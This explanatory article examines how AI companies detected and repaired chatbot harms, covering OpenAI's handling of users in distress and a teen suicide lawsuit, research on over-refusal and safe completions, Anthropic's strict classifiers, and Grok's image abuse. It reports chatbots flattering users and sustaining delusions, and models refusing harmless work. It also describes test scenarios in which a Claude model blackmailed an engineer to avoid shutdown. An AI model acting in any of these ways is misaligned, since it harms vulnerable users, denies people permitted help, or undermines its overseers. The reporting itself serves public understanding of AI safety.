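In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI let other companies build products on its language model. One of these products was Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and many of its users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger thought letting Replika use the model was risky, but some colleagues argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

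| Date | What happened | What OpenAI knew or repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Krueger's tests produce dangerous guidance | Could have known that vulnerable users were at risk |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI starts training its models not to give self-harm instructions | Partial repair |
| 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which uses OpenAI's technology, makes threats in long conversations | Could have known that long chats can go wrong |
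| March 2025 | OpenAI and MIT publish their study of heavy users; executives receive the emails | Knew that something was wrong, but not how widespread it was |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine dies | Could have known, if his family is right about the warnings OpenAI's systems recorded |
| June 2025 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, tells staff about work to protect vulnerable users | Knew, and was working on repairs |
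| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI says GPT-4o had missed signs of delusion and emotional dependency | Added reminders to take a break |
| Later in August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default model; Raine's parents sue | Partial repair; OpenAI says its safeguards can weaken in long chats |
| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-5 | Main repair |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Last users of the older model lose access |

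The length of the delay depends on when one starts counting. By 2020, some staff knew that a language model could give dangerous advice to vulnerable people, and OpenAI later trained its models against one form of such advice. A chatbot that sustained a delusion for weeks was a different problem, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the March emails "got it on our radar" as behaviour the company hadn't seen before.

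March 2025 is therefore a fair date from which to measure the response to delusions. OpenAI had known about the danger of suicide for years, so the question there is why its safeguards still failed.

### The warnings in Adam Raine's chats

Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's conversations in real time. According to the complaint quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen’s Suicide*, messages flagged for self-harm rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%.

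A rising count of flags for one person is much stronger evidence than a single flag. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, a teenager who sends 500 harmless messages a week would get a false flag about once every two weeks, so 20 flags in one week would be very unlikely to be chance. A few harmless users, such as a novelist writing about suicide, would still get that many, because the classifier's errors in one person's chats tend to have the same cause. But so few accounts would have counts this high that reviewers could look at the worst of them.

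According to Courthouse News, the parents say the classifier also missed the last photograph of a noose their son sent, scoring it 0% for self-harm risk. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, without referring to Raine, that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. The company said it sent threats against other people to human reviewers, but it described no similar review for users who might harm themselves. A higher score might therefore have blocked a reply without alerting anyone.

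OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. Both sides' figures could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline repeatedly and still give a dangerous answer later in the same chat. OpenAI itself has described this weakness in its safeguards.

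The family's amended complaint, summarized in *News Alert* (2025), makes the more serious allegation that OpenAI, to increase engagement, twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards before Raine's death. If a court agrees, OpenAI would have caused part of the delay itself, because it would have had to restore protections it had removed. So far, the allegation is the plaintiffs' reading of OpenAI's policy documents.

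### How long other repairs took

The table compares this case with other incidents. "To act" means the first measure that limited the harm, and "to repair the cause" means a change to whatever produced the bad replies.

| Incident | To detect | To act | To repair the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in distress, 2025 | Unclear; executives had the emails in March | Four to five months after the emails | Six to seven months after the emails |
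| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Three days after the release began | Same day, with a prompt edit | More than three months, with GPT-5 |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Overnight | Hours | Days, by deleting old instructions |
| Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats | Unclear; OpenAI's system detected the account in June 2025 | Same month, with a ban | About 16 months, with new limits on replies |
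| Bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | Days after launch | Days, by suspending the model | 18 days after the suspension, with a new classifier |
| Claude Fable 5's weaker replies about suicide, June 2026 | Before release | By release, with prompt edits | No clear improvement in the model after three months |

Companies acted fastest when thousands of people could see the fault or when a test had measured it before release. The two slowest cases involved private conversations.

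Changing the model itself usually takes months, even after a company has limited the damage. Tracing the cause can also be slow. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models had a mostly harmless habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI published it more than five months after releasing the first model with the habit.

### Looking for other harms, without the right tests

Repairs were delayed partly because OpenAI's investigators were looking for other harms, such as fraud. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report this without naming a source, but it fits the company's public reports. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes an October 2025 report that concentrated on scams, cyberattacks and government-linked propaganda. In that report, OpenAI explained that it looks for patterns in the behaviour of "threat actors". That method suits finding a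 criminal network, but not finding someone who is losing touch with reality and isn't attacking anybody.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI also had too few people. It hired thousands after ChatGPT's success, but it hasn't published how many were working on users' distress in early 2025. Adding investigators without changing their instructions would have uncovered more fraud rather than more users in distress.

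Missing tests are a better documented cause of slow repairs. OpenAI admitted that it had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Without test scores, employees who are worried about a model have little evidence to weigh against a favourable A/B test, and they can't show that a repair has worked.

### Training cycles and clinical advice

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. A repair that isn't ready for one update may therefore have to wait more than two months for the next. The company could release a special update sooner, but it would still have to test everything else the new weights might have changed.

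For the October update, OpenAI also had to define a good reply and have clinicians review the definitions. In August, OpenAI said it had worked with more than 90 physicians on how ChatGPT should respond in critical moments. By late October, more than 170 clinicians had contributed. They often disagreed about individual replies, so OpenAI had to choose a policy before training a model to follow it.

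These explanations are based on OpenAI's own statements and are plausible, but the company hasn't said how long each step took. Heidecke's presentation suggests that the work was under way by June. Much less is known about what OpenAI did for distressed users between March and June. Sam Altman had forwarded the emails to a few colleagues and asked them to look into it.

A training cycle also can't explain why the break reminder took so long, because the reminder is a pop-up message that OpenAI could have added without retraining a model.

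### Did lawyers slow the repairs?

There is no public evidence that legal concerns delayed OpenAI's repairs, although a company facing lawsuits might hesitate to change a product in case the change looks like an admission of fault. OpenAI acknowledged GPT-4o's failures with delusion and dependency on 4 August, three weeks before the Raine family sued.

The lawsuit may even have sped up OpenAI's response. On the day the family filed it, OpenAI wrote that it had planned to share more about its safeguards after its next major update, but that recent "heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to do so immediately. A week later it announced a 120-day plan that included parental controls and routing, though it said this work was already under way and that it had begun building tools for families earlier in the year. The timing is therefore good evidence that publicity sped up the announcements, but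 weaker evidence that it sped up the repairs.

OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". Lawyers could still have affected what the company published about past failures, and outsiders could not easily tell.

### Commercial pressure

Researchers on the MIT study suggested encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it, and three unnamed employees said some colleagues doubted the study because of its size and design. The idea made no progress until after reports of severe harm. OpenAI introduced the reminders on 4 August, more than four months after publishing the study.

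The study couldn't prove that heavy use caused people's problems, so the doubts about it were reasonable. But a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so OpenAI didn't need strong proof to try one. The company also had a commercial reason to be wary, because a reminder could reduce how much people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in an interview that OpenAI had begun tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, which he said was controversial at the time. No public source shows that anyone rejected the reminder because it might reduce use.

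In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This account comes from four anonymous employees with access to the company's Slack. It is worrying evidence about OpenAI's priorities that autumn, but the declaration came too late to explain why users had been waiting since March.

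Altman then declared a "code red" in December and postponed projects such as advertising in order to improve ChatGPT. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described such alerts as standard practice at many businesses, according to Fortune (2025).

Customer demand delayed the withdrawal of GPT-4o. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after they complained, and it stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. When OpenAI (2026) announced the model's removal, it said that some subscribers had needed more time to adapt and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

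The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a less comfortable explanation from The Wall Street Journal, which reported that officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. The model had also helped ChatGPT gain large numbers of daily users in 2024 and 2025. The officials are unnamed, but OpenAI's announcement shows that it restored the model because customers asked for it.

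There were also non-commercial reasons to keep GPT-4o available. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and others feared that losing it would hurt people who depended on it. By October, OpenAI was also routing sensitive messages from older models to safer ones, which gave GPT-4o's remaining users some protection when the router recognised the danger.

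### Does a company have to release a chatbot to find its faults?

OpenAI argues that tests can't predict every problem and that real use helps it spot subtle ones, such as changes in tone. It also says that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Testers would have struggled to reproduce three weeks of conversation with a man who thinks he has discovered a new mathematics, especially before anyone knew that such conversations happened.

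Krueger told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She is a strong source because she spoke under her own name about tests she had run herself. But her warning was about dependence and dangerous advice, which doesn't mean she or anyone else could have predicted how GPT-4o would behave in a particular chat.

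Both can be right, because a company can know that a kind of harm is likely without knowing what it will look like. But if some harms can be discovered only after release, as OpenAI argues, a company has to look for them then. In early 2025 OpenAI was not searching conversations for psychological distress, even though the 2020 warnings gave it a reason to search for distress first.

Companies also have good reason not to rush a repair. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o partly to avoid introducing new problems. How long to wait depends on how much harm continues in the meantime. In an invented example, each week without a repair leads to 1,000 harmful conversations. If the company releases the repair immediately, there is a 10% chance that it contains a fault that would cause 20,000 more. A week of testing reduces that chance to 4%:

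harm avoided by a week of testing = (0.10 − 0.04) × 20,000 = 1,200

harm that continues during that week = 1,000

The first week of testing is barely worth it. If a second week reduced the chance of a serious fault only from 4% to 3%, it would avoid 200 harmful conversations but allow another 1,000 while the repair is delayed, so the company should release the repair after one week. A temporary measure such as a prompt edit can make further testing more worthwhile because it reduces harm in the meantime. Even the first week is hard to justify for a break reminder, which is unlikely to cause a serious fault.

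### Are repairs getting faster?

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI said it was researching how to make ChatGPT respond safely when someone mentioned suicide in one chat and later started another. It described the finished repair, called "safety summaries", on 14 May 2026, more than eight months later.

Repairing how chatbots behave in long chats has also taken several rounds of work. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations. That month Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford whose lab helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made its safeguards in long chats meaningfully more reliable.

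In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% in its tests. If that means the share of safe replies rose by half, it was at most two-thirds before the update, because the new share can't exceed 100%. The tests must have been harder than October's, and they showed a large problem that the earlier score didn't reflect.

Alerts to friends and relatives took a similar time to introduce. OpenAI suggested in August 2025 that adults might choose someone for ChatGPT to contact in severe cases, and began offering this in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says that trained staff review each case before ChatGPT sends an alert, aiming to finish in under an hour. This could bring help to one person much faster than any retraining, but it works only for people who chose a contact beforehand, and it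 covers only self-harm. OpenAI hasn't said how often it meets the one-hour target.

Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests that better detection does not always make retraining faster. The company knew before release that the model had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide, and it had a prompt ready. Three months later, its tests showed no clear improvement in the model itself.

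Better evidence would require companies to publish their response times. In December 2025, 42 US attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, they asked for safety tests and recall procedures, and wanted the companies to commit by 16 January 2026. Storyboard18 reports that they also asked companies to publish timelines for detecting and responding to sycophantic and delusional replies. OpenAI's posts about mental health in February and May 2026 describe new safeguards and tests, but not how long the company takes to repair a fault after someone reports it.

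## When does a repair go too far?

A repair can stop one kind of harm but make the chatbot worse for everyone else. Usually the chatbot starts to refuse or deflect harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. A repair can also make it cold towards people who relied on its warmth, or lead it to give absurd answers. These problems are easy to overlook because hardly anyone sues over a refusal, as a family might over a dangerous reply.

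### Why harmless requests get refused

Safety training shows a model many harmful requests paired with refusals. The examples don't mark which part of a request makes it harmful, so the model may learn to react to a single word, such as "kill". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. When developers strengthen training so that a model refuses more harmful requests, it often also refuses more harmless requests that resemble them.

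Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose a training set contains 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, and that "kill" appears in 100 of the harmful ones and five of the harmless ones. A model that judged by this word alone would treat a request containing it as 95% likely to be harmful (100 ÷ 105). But suppose that only one real message in 1,000 is harmful, and that the word is as common in each kind of message as it was in training. A million messages would then include:

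harmful messages with "kill": 1,000 × 20% = 200

harmless messages with "kill": 999,000 × 1% = 9,990

Only about 2% of the messages with the word "kill" are harmful. Real models use much more than one word, but a lopsided training set can mislead them about phrases and topics in the same way. The remedy, as with a classifier, is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. With 95 more harmless requests containing "kill", the word would be equally common in both halves of the training set, and the model would have to use the rest of the sentence.

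Users can't always avoid a mistaken refusal by explaining why they are asking. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused harmless requests more often when the prompt described a legal role. It also cites research in which stating that a cybersecurity task was authorised increased refusals. This may be because jailbreaks often include claims of permission, so models treat such claims as a sign of misuse.

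### How researchers measure over-refusal

The best-known early test, XSTest, has 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. OR-Bench later extended the idea to 80,000 prompts in ten categories. Neither is much use without a matching test of harmful requests, because a model could get a perfect score by answering everything. XSTest therefore also has 200 unsafe prompts, and *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines the two sets into one error rate:

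(250 ÷ 450) × share of safe prompts refused + (200 ÷ 450) × share of unsafe prompts answered

A model that refused everything would have an error rate of 56%, and one that answered everything would have 44%.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told its human raters to count a reply as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the main thing the user asked for, or if it dwelt on risks instead of answering. FalseReject, a newer benchmark, gives credit for a safe partial answer, so the same cautious reply could fail one test and pass the other.

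The older over-refusal tests are now too easy for leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public tests and found that the classic over-refusal sets left little room for improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) likewise reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Claude Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. However, it also reports that the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

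Repairs are harder to get right in specialised work. Anthropic says that in programming tasks related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. The company also qualifies Sonnet 5's improvement on sycophancy by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that a repair for flattery can also go too far.

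A company can miss over-refusal if it tests a repair only on ordinary questions. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined two jailbreak defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, that add text to the prompt. They caused refusals less than 1% of the time on average on science, maths and coding questions, but raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, which checks whether models refuse safe questions that resemble harmful ones.

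### Training on the answer instead of the request

OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5 partly to avoid this trade-off. Its earlier models learned to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that this decision could depend on how the request was worded. When two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, OpenAI's o3 answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen".

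Their method, safe completions, judges the reply instead. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two. A reply can count as helpful if it does what the user asked or serves the user's underlying aims in another way.

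The scores below are invented. They show why it matters that OpenAI multiplies the two numbers instead of averaging them.

| Reply to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Multiplied | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Useful answer with one detail too many | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| General explanation and safe alternatives | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

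Averaging the helpfulness and safety scores gives the dangerous instructions almost as much reward as the refusal. Multiplying the scores gives those instructions no reward, however helpful they are, while a bare refusal still gets very little.

OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on wrongdoing, changing the test from whether a user was seeking instructions for something illegal to whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to doing harm. Under the new test, ChatGPT can describe in general terms how car thieves operate, but it should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to hurt someone.

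To isolate the effect, the researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Comparison | Replies judged safe | More helpful reply (rest were ties) |
|---|---|---|
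| Safe completions vs refusal training, smaller model | 90% vs 87% | 53% vs 30% |
| GPT-5 Thinking vs o3 | 90% vs 85% | 56% vs 32% |

GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. On a set of biology prompts, automated grading rated 15% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's.

This is good evidence that the method produces better replies to risky questions, but weaker evidence that it fixes over-refusal. In the smaller model, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale, and only slightly on harmless and ambiguous ones. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score even when refusing is right, so part of the large gain comes from more informative refusals. The smaller model also became slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal acts, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures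 were probably minor.

### Gemini's impossible soldiers

Overcorrection can distort a system's output as well as cause refusals. Image generators tend to reproduce stereotypes, for example by drawing nearly every chief executive as a white man. In February 2024, Google's Gemini had the opposite problem. It drew German soldiers of 1943 and American founding fathers as people of various races, and sometimes refused to draw white people at all. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

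Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president then in charge of Gemini, gave two explanations. Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and treated some innocuous prompts as sensitive. In both cases, the model applied a rule that suited many requests to others that only resembled them, which is the same kind of error that safety training causes with the word "kill".

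A small test set of historical prompts would probably have exposed the fault before release. Repairing it took much longer than finding it, and Google began restoring images of people six months later, at first only for paying subscribers.

### The colder GPT-5

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. The new model was less validating and pushed back against delusions, and experts agreed that it was safer. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users told OpenAI it was colder and they felt they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman said that paying users would get GPT-4o back. The following week, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer.

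The protests don't prove that the repair went too far. Users had also preferred HH, the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April, and GPT-4o may have been harming some of the people who missed it most. But a chatbot can be warm without agreeing. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to the man who thinks aircraft are stealing his thoughts, the chatbot is kind but still tells him that no aircraft can do this. If GPT-5 sounded cold when it disagreed, OpenAI could make it warmer without making it agree more, whereas bringing back GPT-4o restored both the warmth and the agreement.

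By mid-October, Altman was ready to loosen the restrictions further. He wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could act like a friend again for those who wanted one. That was optimistic, because in the clinicians' ratings that OpenAI published later that month, undesired replies in difficult conversations had fallen by 39–52% from GPT-4o's level, so roughly half or more remained.

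GPT-4o stayed available to paying users until 13 February 2026. OpenAI said 0.1% of users chose it each day, which was probably hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users. OpenAI's newer models let them adjust how warm the chatbot sounded, and this time the company gave them about two weeks' notice, though that is still short for someone deeply attached to one model.

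### When caution hurts someone in distress

OpenAI staff had seen this attachment years earlier. Steven Adler told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika, a companion app then built on OpenAI's technology, began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

Replika's makers provoked the same reaction on a larger scale in February 2023. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, the company blocked erotic roleplay for everyone. Users said companions they had known for years had become distant or no longer seemed like themselves, and moderators of a large Replika forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March the company restored the old behaviour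 for people who had joined before February.

Both the regulator's concerns and the users' complaints were reasonable. A company that has let people grow attached to its chatbot can harm them by ending the relationship overnight. It could reduce that risk by warning users, explaining the change and phasing it in, but it shouldn't delay the change if the chatbot is encouraging someone to hurt themselves.

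Stock hotline messages are a milder form of the same problem. A crisis line can save a life, and a chatbot can easily show its number. But if it gives only the number, someone who has just described months of depression gets the same reply as everyone else. Nina Vasan, the Stanford psychiatrist whose lab helped compare the two models, praised GPT-5 for giving advice suited to the person's condition and symptoms instead of a generic recommendation to call a hotline. Her finding suggests that companies can make a model safer without making it more distant.

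Ending a chat is harder to judge. Stopping a conversation that is going badly may be right when the user is planning violence, but a person in despair may take it as one more rejection. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies for Jafari and colleagues disagreed about a similar choice between immediate safety and keeping the person engaged.

Clinical evidence also supports more caution. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5–15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. That is around a hundred times the 0.07% of weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Most people in the larger group will never have a crisis, but they may be easier to draw into one. The MIT lab that had studied heavy users with OpenAI also found that GPT-5, though much better in simulated crises,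 still faltered when people said they felt addicted to chatbots.

The evidence on the other side comes largely from people who posted about their loss. It shows that their distress was real, but not how common it was or how many other users were better off with a less agreeable chatbot.

### How often did Fable 5's safeguards misfire?

Anthropic overcorrected on purpose when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the company admitted at launch that they were "still stricter than would be ideal" (Anthropic). Outside testers, whose results *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects, saw the safeguards act much more often than Anthropic's own figure suggests:

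| Source | What it counted | Share rerouted or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a broad set of tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long, complex tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures don't necessarily conflict, because most people never ask about virology, while tests for advanced models are full of science. None of them measures how often the safeguards misfire, because they include requests that Anthropic meant to block. But if one of every 1,000 sessions were malicious and the safeguards acted in 50 of the 1,000, at least 49 of those 50 would involve a harmless user.

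The effect on specialists was severe. Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93% to 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer. In a CSO article reposted on longform.social, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response and basic forensics.

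*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blog review of the model's safety report, defends Anthropic's choice. It argues that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without strong safeguards, so the realistic alternative was for users to get the weaker model all the time rather than 5% of the time. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those on which Opus 4.8 took over, while Opus 4.8 working by itself passed 15.8%. The tasks in each group differed, but a fallback seems to have left users no worse off than if they had used Opus 4.8 from the start.

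The argument is weaker for businesses that used Fable 5 through its API, because a flagged request got no answer unless the business had turned on the fallback.

It also doesn't justify the classifier that Anthropic added later in June, after the Amazon researchers' bypass. That classifier flagged more harmless coding requests to stop what Anthropic described as routine defensive work. Anthropic had a strong reason to accept the extra flags, because the US government had restricted the model over the report, but by its own account the repair added little safety.

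Anthropic then loosened the safeguards in stages, starting with the biology classifier in August. Some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions with Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which mostly helps the people who maintain it. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers more often work without the source code. Its safeguards intervene by mistake less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to intervene than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

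The improvement came too late for some customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

Some misfires are also hard for users to understand. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers in Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Low over-refusal scores for the model itself wouldn't reveal classifier misfires. Fable 5 had low scores at launch, while the classifiers around it were blocking almost every biology question.

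Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply to use Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards. Anthropic can then check who they are instead of guessing from a single message.

### Limits that ignore the user's reason

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks. In a passage Constantin quotes, the company wrote that the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". One objection is that a historian, a teacher or a survivor gets the same restricted answer as someone who admires the attacker.

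OpenAI has said little to defend this rule, beyond describing violence safeguards as a new problem in recognising and responding to risk. But the rule fits the reasoning behind safe completions. An attacker can claim to be a historian, and ChatGPT can't check whether that's true, so OpenAI restricts what the reply contains.

Critics could answer that a determined attacker will find much of the detail elsewhere. This weakens the case for the limits, but it also means that the historian loses less. A chatbot would mainly help by collecting scattered details, reconstructing the attack and comparing it with others, which is what OpenAI is restricting. For most people this seems a small loss, provided that ChatGPT applies the rule to the details of attacks and doesn't avoid every question that mentions one.

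OpenAI estimates age from signals such as behaviour, so it will sometimes apply its broader limits for teenagers to adults. Those adults can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI has not announced a similar way for a historian to get a fuller answer.

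## Why do repaired failures return?

A chatbot can slip back into a fault months after the company repaired it. Users may present the same problem in a form the repair didn't cover, or talk for so long that the safeguards weaken. The company may have left the cause in its training data, or later training may have undone the repair. In the radio example, each cause would look different:

| Cause | How the failure returns |
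|---|---|
| Uncovered variants | The chatbot denies that songs carry messages but tells another user that number plates do |
| Long conversations | It disagrees with the man on the first day and agrees with him in the third week |
| A cause left in the training data | A reward for enthusiastic replies stays in place, and the next model agrees with him again |
| Later training | An update that makes the chatbot less preachy also makes it less willing to disagree |

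### Variants the repair never covered

The obvious way to repair a model that fails a test is to train it on many similar cases, but this can leave most of the failures in place. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Anthropic to repair a different kind of failure this way. In fictional scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes acted unethically to reach a goal, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

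Training on replies that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these replies cut it to about 1%. The researchers then got the same result with one twenty-eighth as much text, using conversations very different from the test, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and Claude answered thoughtfully. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader set of behaviour tests.

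Training on close copies of a test also makes the test less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never used blackmail in them. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training makes sense for a narrow fault, such as one particular jailbreak. The Rapid Response experiment is consistent with this view, since its retrained filter also stopped most modified versions of the attacks it had learned from.

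Agreeing with delusions is probably a broader fault, so a company may do better to train on replies that explain why agreement would hurt the user. In another experiment, Anthropic gave models different written explanations for the same cheese preferences, then trained them on identical examples of those preferences. The models applied different values to new subjects, such as art and transport. This was a toy example, but it shows that a model can learn the wrong lesson from examples alone.

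Chatbots in public use show similar gaps. In November 2025 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on teenagers' mental health. Its report, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), found that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but still failed across other conditions, including eating disorders, mania and psychosis. Companies had repaired the failures that led to lawsuits and headlines, but teenagers with related problems benefited much less.

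### Did Grok's image limits hold?

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter real photos of women and children, for example by removing their clothes. Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to estimates reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). On 9 January, X limited image editing to paying users, who could still use it to undress people, according to Futurism's timeline. Malaysia and Indonesia had banned access to Grok by 11 January. X later said it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the abuse.

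Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then tested the new limits. Malwarebytes reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts (82%), including 31 where the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, it did so for 29 of 43 prompts (67%), a drop that could be chance with so few prompts. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts, so a better repair was possible.

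The limits reduced the number of images Grok's public account produced, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. But the repair was narrow. It stopped the more obvious requests while leaving workarounds, and it protected women better than men, as Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports. In June 2026, WIRED found that sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on the platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

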